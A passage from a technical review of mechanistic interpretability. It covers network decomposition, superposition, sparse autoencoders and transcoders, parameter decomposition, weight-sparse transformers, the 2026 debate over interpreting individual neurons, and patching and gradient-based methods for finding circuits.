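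In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (April 2026), Lee, Seong and colleagues applied a stricter test by trying to split classifiers into one subnetwork per class. Together, the subnetworks had to agree with the original on at least 90% of borderline inputs, where the two highest scores are close. Each had to leave out at least 30% of the original units, and any two could share at most half of their combined set of units. The limits on size and overlap matter because a standard pruning method agreed with the original on 99% of borderline inputs, but only by using almost the same subnetwork for every class.

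Only one of the four networks passed, a small language model that sorted short texts into 14 categories. The subnetworks disagreed with it on 5.2% of borderline inputs. The same design failed when sorting news articles into four categories, with 21% disagreement, and both image classifiers also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can largely pass such a test and vision models often can't, but one success and one failure are weak evidence for the claim about language models.

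Even the success is hard to interpret. Each subnetwork kept half the units, and two random halves would overlap by about 0.33 on this measure. The largest overlap in the successful network was 0.36, so the result doesn't show that each class has its own units. The test also splits networks by class rather than by subproblem. Cars and lorries both have wheels, so a network that detects wheels once and uses the result for both classes might fail the test because it is hierarchical.

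### Do language models work in steps?

Early evidence against composition in language models came from their mistakes. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that models did poorly on multi-step problems. They attributed many of the models' successes to matching patterns from the training data. Models have since become much better at such problems, partly because they now write out intermediate steps. Each written step becomes an input to the next, so a model no longer has to compute the whole solution in one pass through its layers. We therefore can't infer from better answers how much composition happens within a single pass.

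We can't learn much about this from a system's mistakes either. As Lepori and colleagues point out, a system could represent colour and shape separately and still label a blue circle as red because it treats blue as very unlikely.

Within a single pass, a step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, so problems with more steps should use more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this on the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 by skipping one layer at a time and recording how much the later computation changed. The layers that mattered were no deeper for hard mathematics problems than for easy ones, or for factual questions with many steps than for those with few. In a simple arithmetic problem, the numbers for every step stayed important until about the middle of the network, though those for later steps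 should have mattered for longer.

The second half of the layers mostly refined the next-token prediction. Skipping those layers had little effect on the computation at later tokens. Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one trained separately. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model did the same work in smaller steps.

These findings count against the idea that a model uses additional layers for each step of a problem, but they don't rule out composition. Most of the results come from ten mathematics word problems, and a model might solve two subproblems in the first half of its layers even if it doesn't use more layers for a third. Csordás and colleagues also found scattered pairs of layers that build on each other, as induction heads do, and other researchers have traced two-step reasoning within a single forward pass.

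### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for learned subproblems because we know how people split it up. Schoolchildren add one column at a time and carry. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found no such procedure in four language models, including two versions of Llama 3. They studied short problems, such as 226 − 68, that the models answered correctly. For the smaller Llama 3, the numbers and answers went no higher than 1,000, so that each was a single token.

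The researchers first ablated the parts of each model one at a time to find which ones mattered. In the smaller Llama 3, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operation to the final position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network produced the answer there. When the researchers ablated everything outside this circuit, the correct answer's score stayed at 96% of its normal level. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high.

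Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of rule and automatically matched 91% of the most important neurons to them. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because many weak rules each favour some answers, and the correct answer gets the most support.

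A bag of heuristics still splits the problem into parts. For 226 − 68, the first neuron favours 150 to 180. A neuron that favoured answers ending in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and other rules could decide between them. In modular addition, each frequency similarly narrows down the answer. Unlike the steps in school arithmetic, most of the rules work in parallel, without using one another's results. Herbert Simon would have called this a flat hierarchy, one with many parts at the same level. It still has some depth, because neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

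The clicking safe analogy suggests why training might lead to such a mechanism. Each rule slightly improves the model's guesses even without the others, whereas a procedure for carrying digits is much less useful until most of its steps work. Nikankin and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that heuristics already accounted for most of the models' arithmetic early in training. If it's right, the same training pressure can produce a deep hierarchy in one task and a flat collection of rules in another.

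### When a task's structure becomes the network's

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from roughly the number of examples that Cagnetta and colleagues had found. They didn't prove that shallow networks need exponentially more examples. Their network also had the unusual advantages of grouping its inputs exactly as the hierarchy does and being trained one layer at a time, whereas ordinary training changes all the layers together.

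Their proof relies on three conditions. First, the output must be correlated with the lower-level parts, so that the early layers can learn something before the later ones work. Second, an early layer must not fit parts of the task that belong to later layers, because later training can't correct that mistake. Third, what an early layer learns must be useful to the next one, even if it doesn't match the exact features that generated the data. Ren and colleagues say that these conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The second condition holds almost automatically when the training data include intermediate results, as they do when a model learns from worked solutions.

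Together with the experiments, this suggests that a hierarchy in the task is likely to become one in the network if:

- each subproblem has few inputs, and the network has enough layers to solve the subproblems in order;
- solving one subproblem reduces the error before the network can solve the rest;
- the training set is large enough for that benefit to stand out from the noise;
- training changes the internal features, and later layers can build on them;
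- no collection of simpler rules works nearly as well on the training data.

The evidence is strongest for the second condition, because removing the correlations made deep networks fail. The last condition is a conjecture based on the arithmetic results.

Even if all five conditions hold, the parts may be hard to separate. The Random Hierarchy Model predicts the layer at which a network stops distinguishing two synonyms, but not which neurons are responsible. One set of neurons could handle several subproblems at once. The network would then not be nearly decomposable, even though the task has a clear hierarchy.

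## Into what parts should a network be divided?

To find subproblems inside a trained network, researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. The same computation can look simple when divided into one set of parts and complicated when divided into another. In the earlier example of two networks that process coloured objects, network A has one neuron for colour, while network B uses both of its neurons to represent it. Ideally, each part would have a short description, only a few parts would matter for any one input, and the parts together would behave like the original network.

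### Layers, attention heads and neurons

The code that defines a network already divides it into layers, heads and neurons, so researchers don't have to search for these parts. Layers are too large for most purposes. One MLP block can contain thousands of neurons, and knowing that the block matters for an answer leaves almost everything about it unexplained.

Attention heads are smaller, and some have a clear function, such as attending to the previous token. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that many heads, like many neurons, seem to correspond to several unrelated concepts. A single computation can also involve several heads, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found in a small language model. Dividing a network into heads would then split up a single computation and mix its pieces with those of other computations.

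Neurons are the smallest of the ready-made parts. We have some reason to expect them to be meaningful, because the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately. Yet many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing only that this neuron is active, we can't tell which of the four is present. Such neurons also seemed common by the methods of the time. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%.

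### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A network can still give each feature its own direction, but the directions can't all be orthogonal.

A layer of two neurons, whose activations can be negative, is enough to show how this works. Suppose that it stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

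$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To check whether a feature is present, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. Two neurons have therefore stored three features. The first neuron takes part in all three, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who studied it alone.

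Superposition fails when features occur together. If the first two are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of them seems to have half its true strength. Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Many properties of text are sparse, and few passages contain both Korean and a web request. Larger layers also have much more room. In a layer of 512 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.04, so the layer can hold far more than 512 directions that barely interfere with one another.

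In 2022, Anthropic researchers showed that tiny networks learn to store features in this way when the features are rare enough in the training data. If large networks do the same, a neuron is just where several features happen to overlap, and researchers have to find the directions that represent features instead. For this reason, much of the field moved from studying neurons to using sparse autoencoders.

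Researchers observe polysemanticity, but superposition is only one possible explanation for it. Bricken and colleagues gave an example of polysemanticity without superposition. They had first tried to prevent superposition by training networks in which only a few neurons, or even just one, could be active at a time, but the neurons remained polysemantic. A simple example shows why. A network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common features that each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among the other three. Its average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for the first two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken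 and colleagues concluded that they could not design a network with fully monosemantic neurons and would have to separate the features after training.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes how active each feature is in a layer's activations $x$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from the directions of a few features in a large dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

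Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The table of weights $W_e$, the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the directions all come from training, which minimises

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. In the example with three features in two neurons, a dictionary containing $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ needs only one active feature for each input. A dictionary made of the neurons' axes would need two each for $d_2$ and $d_3$, so the penalty favours the original features.

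Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on eight billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. Most of its features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Later designs mainly change how the SAE stays sparse, because the L1 penalty also weakens features that should be active. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

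SAEs are expensive to train on large models, and someone then has to interpret many thousands of features for each layer. They also only approximate the model's activations. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations at one layer. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually did about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

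A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

An SAE describes the network's state at one point, whereas a transcoder replaces a step of the computation. Each of its features detects one direction in the step's input and adds another to its output, so researchers can follow how features in one layer influence those in the next without working through the neurons in between. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the transcoder's simple functions have a different form from the block they replace, which makes it hard to relate an explanation to the network's weights or to predict the effect of editing them. Transcoders also don't cover attention, and researchers have struggled to find one method that suits both attention and MLP layers.

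Despite these problems, SAE and transcoder features are still the easiest for outsiders to inspect. In 2026, the public website Neuronpedia offered them for dozens of open models, including versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and users could search more than 50 million features and other directions.

### Features that split and combine

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs, one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Features for mathematics in general were likewise replaced by features for particular kinds. This looks like a hierarchy, with larger dictionaries showing finer branches of the same tree.

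Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features, none of which can be divided further.

To test completeness, they moved features between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768. For example, the larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller one had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely rather than just representing it coarsely.

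Some features in the larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one, which doesn't happen in a tree where branches only divide. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and both properties have a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for the separate features and $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, for a single blue-square feature. The penalty therefore favours the combination, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

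The same pressure can leave gaps in general features. Suppose an SAE has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Every mention of a dog should activate both, but the SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the animal direction to the dog feature and leaving the animal feature inactive for dogs. The feature that seemed to represent all animals then represents all animals except dogs. David Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it absorption. It is a serious problem for explanations, because someone who tested the feature only on cats and horses would have no reason to expect the exception.

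Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, try to prevent this by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone, training minimises

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

for several values of $m$, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. If "animal" is among them and "dog" is not, the animal feature has to be active for dogs too. This reduces absorption, usually at some cost in reconstruction. It also gives the features explicit levels, though a person still chooses how many levels there are and how large to make them.

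Leask and colleagues also tested whether features could be divided further. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of a large SAE's 49,152 features, using about four of the meta-SAE's 2,304 features to represent each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may be in the remainder. The finding that features can be divided is therefore less secure than the finding that small dictionaries are incomplete.

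Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for using SAE features as the levels of a hierarchical decomposition. The levels come from the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, not from the order in which the network computes things. For example, the direction for Einstein may be close to a sum of the directions for scientists and Germany even if the network used neither to recognise the name.

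### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. It tries to write the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter for any one input.

A matrix of four weights shows how the choice of components matters. Both of the following sums give the same matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

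Suppose one of the two inputs is zero in every training example. For the input (3, 0), the first sum needs only its first component, because the second multiplies the 3 by zero. We could remove the second component, or shrink it by any amount, without changing the output. The second sum needs both components, so parameter decomposition would choose the first sum. The best components therefore depend on the data as well as the weights.

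*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and tested it on three toy models. The method uses attribution to estimate which components matter for an input, runs the network with only the top few, and trains those to give the original output. Each component is a full set of weights, so it takes as much memory as the whole network. Splitting a model of 67 million weights into 10,000 such components would require storing 670 billion numbers. Researchers also have to decide in advance how many components an input should need, and the method works only within a narrow range of such settings.

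Stochastic parameter decomposition, from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, uses much smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into subcomponents that each detect one direction, $V_c$, and write another, $U_c$:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

For a matrix with 512 rows and 2,048 columns, a subcomponent takes 2,560 numbers, while a full matrix takes about a million. For every input, small auxiliary networks predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent, from 0 (dispensable) to 1 (essential). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

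$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent stays intact, while a dispensable one shrinks by a random amount. Training requires that the subcomponents add up to the original weights, that the output stay the same under these random ablations, and that the importances be as small as possible. If the method labels something essential as dispensable, a random ablation will sooner or later reveal the mistake.

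These requirements also discourage the needless splitting that affects SAEs. If the method cuts an essential subcomponent in two, both halves are essential, so the total importance doubles. An SAE can freely add a more specific copy of a feature because its directions don't have to add up to anything fixed.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method only on toy models with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted it to transformers. They found the expected two steps in a toy model of induction, and they located subcomponents in one layer of GPT-2 for concepts such as golf and basketball.

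In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the random ablations with adversarial ones. Random ablations rarely hit the worst combination, so the new method searches for the combinations that do the most damage and requires the output to be preserved under those too. They used it to decompose a whole four-layer language model with 67 million weights. According to a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where half of them work, the method divided the model's 24 weight matrices into only about 10,000 subcomponents. Many of these were active in recognisable contexts. The subcomponents split less than transcoder features and were about as easy to interpret. Some spanned multiple attention heads, which is how the researchers found the shared computations. They also edited the weights by hand and changed how the model predicted emoticons, as intended.

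Parameter decomposition comes closest to meeting the intervention test, because its components are pieces of the network rather than a substitute for it. The main doubt is whether it will work on much larger models. *Interpreting language model parameters*, a short announcement of the work, describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about, but some of those have thousands of times as many weights as the model decomposed in that work. Each subcomponent also belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents to describe anything that spans several layers.

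### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this by limiting the number of connections, whereas Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons could be active. When each neuron has few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

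The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the whole network, so a person could check all of them.

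Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. The model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The explanation therefore predicted behaviour on inputs outside the original task, and even in other networks.

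With so few connections, even single weights may have a meaning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. They consider the sparse models extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense models, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, hoping to explain the dense model through the sparse one, but these results are preliminary. Even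 in the sparse models, some neurons with a clear role in one task also responded to other things in ordinary code.

### The return to neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. In October, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the debate much wider.

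Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which offered a circuit in InceptionV1 as an example of superposition. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs, as if the network were using their spare capacity to store it. Superposition requires some later neuron to recover the car feature from that combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. InceptionV1's last layers are hard to interpret, but Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the design. After a few standard improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions with less capacity had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

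In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts them separately. The main figures for language models are preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights: about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

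The 90% estimate depends partly on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this spread to related meanings recursive generalization and considers it much less worrying than an arbitrary mix. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata accepts both points and treats 90% as a rough indication.

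*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports more definite tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of many smaller ones called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and ablated the other 92.2%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

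They then traced what activated each neuron and what its output affected, and grouped the results into modes, or kinds of use. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but this was an easy test because the alternative was random text. In a harder simulation test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage caused by ablating the neuron, relative to the most they could have reversed. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which also affect the model most.

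Earlier studies mostly judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at its output instead. A neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, and only the strength and sign vary. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

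This is a good reason to doubt the older figures, some of which came from explanations that ignored outputs. It doesn't fully replace them, because someone who knows that a neuron adds "John" still can't predict when it will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but needed no labelled examples.

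These findings don't rule out superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, and argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites evidence from one small model, in which the adversarial version of parameter decomposition found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas superposition would lead us to expect more.

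*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet's older design may explain this result, since Cammarata's improvements to InceptionV1 made such a large difference. Cammarata's smaller networks also suggest a limit to using neurons. If one network has a single neuron for cars and a wider one has several for particular cars, the right level of detail depends on the network's width, much as SAE features depend on dictionary size.

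### How many neurons does one token need?

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questioned how far the sparsity result extends, since it came from a single model. The reply tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models, though by very different amounts:

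| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model Tigges and colleagues used also looks less sparse when one counts all its neurons. Each of its MLP blocks has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it intact. With the shared expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the neurons in use, not 7.8%. If the method chooses among all these neurons on equal terms, 12% are enough. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked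 almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens in place of the router. Nobody has repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

The two sides mostly measure different things. Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap ask whether each neuron has one meaning, while inneratom-ai counts how many neurons a model uses at once. Both can be right, because a neuron with one meaning may be among 286,000 that contribute to a prediction. Tigges and colleagues also looked at number, but they reported it as a share, which falls as models get larger even though the number rises.

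The larger numbers don't show that neurons in large models are harder to understand. A larger model predicts text better, so ablation can worsen its predictions more. Bushnaq made a related point about SAEs, that a given rise in loss is worse for a model whose loss is already low. The limit of 2.9% may therefore be stricter for the largest Gemma than for the smallest. The count also covers everything that contributes to the next token, including grammar and style, and neurons are selected by how active they are, not by how much they affect the answer, so a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons.

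However, the number of neurons matters more than the share for keeping an explanation brief. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a list of 286,000 descriptions would be too long to be a usable explanation of one token. As of late November, inneratom-ai was planning a study to test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but had not yet tested it.

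## How are the main contributors to a behaviour found?

Researchers look for the main contributors to a behaviour by changing parts of the network and measuring how the behaviour responds.

A common test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". A capable language model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. To find the parts responsible, researchers usually take five steps:

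1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it, called the metric.
2. Choose a contrasting input, for which the right answer is different.
3. Score each part by how much it contributes to the metric.
4. Keep the $k$ parts with the highest scores. These form the circuit.
5. Test the circuit by ablating everything else, and then by ablating the circuit itself.

The usual metric is the logit difference. A logit is the score that a language model computes for each possible next token, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For the sentence above, the metric is

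$$m = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

A difference of 3 means that "Mary" is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as "John". For the contrasting input, we could change only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

### Ablation and patching

To measure what a part contributes, we have to choose what to put in its place. Suppose that one number in an attention head's output is 7 for the original sentence, 3 for the contrasting one and 5 on average over many similar sentences. Suppose also that the logit difference rises and falls by the same amount as this number. The three common kinds of ablation then give three different answers:

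| Ablation | Replacement | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | 3 | 4 |

The average of 5 may carry information that all the sentences share, for example that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes this shared information too, and it can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Mean and counterfactual ablation remove only what varies between the sentences.

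Activation patching applies counterfactual replacement to one part at a time, in either direction. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the contrasting one and $v(x)$ the activation of part $v$ on input $x$. An arrow means that we overwrite an activation during the run:

$$\text{noising: } m(x) - m\big(x;\, v \leftarrow v(x')\big), \qquad \text{denoising: } m\big(x';\, v \leftarrow v(x)\big) - m(x').$$

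Noising measures how much of the behaviour disappears when we replace one part, and denoising measures how much returns when we restore one part. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency.

If we patch a head, every later part that reads its output receives the change. Path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as a way to study how components affect one another, changes a single route instead. The residual stream is a sum, so we can replace part $i$'s contribution to the input of a later part $j$ and leave everything else in that input as it was:

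$$h_j' = h_j - v_i(x) + v_i(x').$$

If the metric changes, part $i$ influences the answer through part $j$.

Patching gives exact results, but it needs a separate run of the network for each part and each pair of inputs. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the number of connections between parts is far larger.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

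Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Training already relies on a calculation called a backward pass, which starts at the output and works back through the network. It gives the gradient for every activation, meaning how fast the metric changes as that activation changes. We multiply the gradient by the difference between the two inputs:

$$\text{AtP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}.$$

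This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts there are. To score a connection instead of a part, we use the gradient at the input of the receiving part.

The estimate is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly the same between $v(x')$ and $v(x)$. Suppose a neuron with activation $v$ adds $\min(v, 1)$ to the metric, so its contribution stops growing once $v$ reaches 1. If $v$ is 3 on the original input and 0 on the contrasting one, the true effect is 1. But the gradient at $v=3$ is 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.

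Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at $n$ points on the way from one activation to the other:

$$\text{IG}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v(x') + \frac{i}{n}(v(x)-v(x'))}.$$

With ten points, the gradient is 1 at the first three (0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.3, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.9, close to the true effect.

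Relevance patching, or RelP, gets a similar benefit from a single backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. In the example, the neuron turns 3 into 1, so the fixed number is 1/3, and the estimate is $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$. In a transformer, RelP holds fixed the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the multiplier in each neuron's nonlinear function. If $\tilde m$ is the metric computed with these numbers fixed, then

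$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}.$$

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with the product $4X \times 5X$. At $X = 3$ the product equals 180, and setting $X$ to zero removes all 180. The gradient at that point is 120, so the ordinary estimate is $120 \times 3 = 360$, twice the true change.

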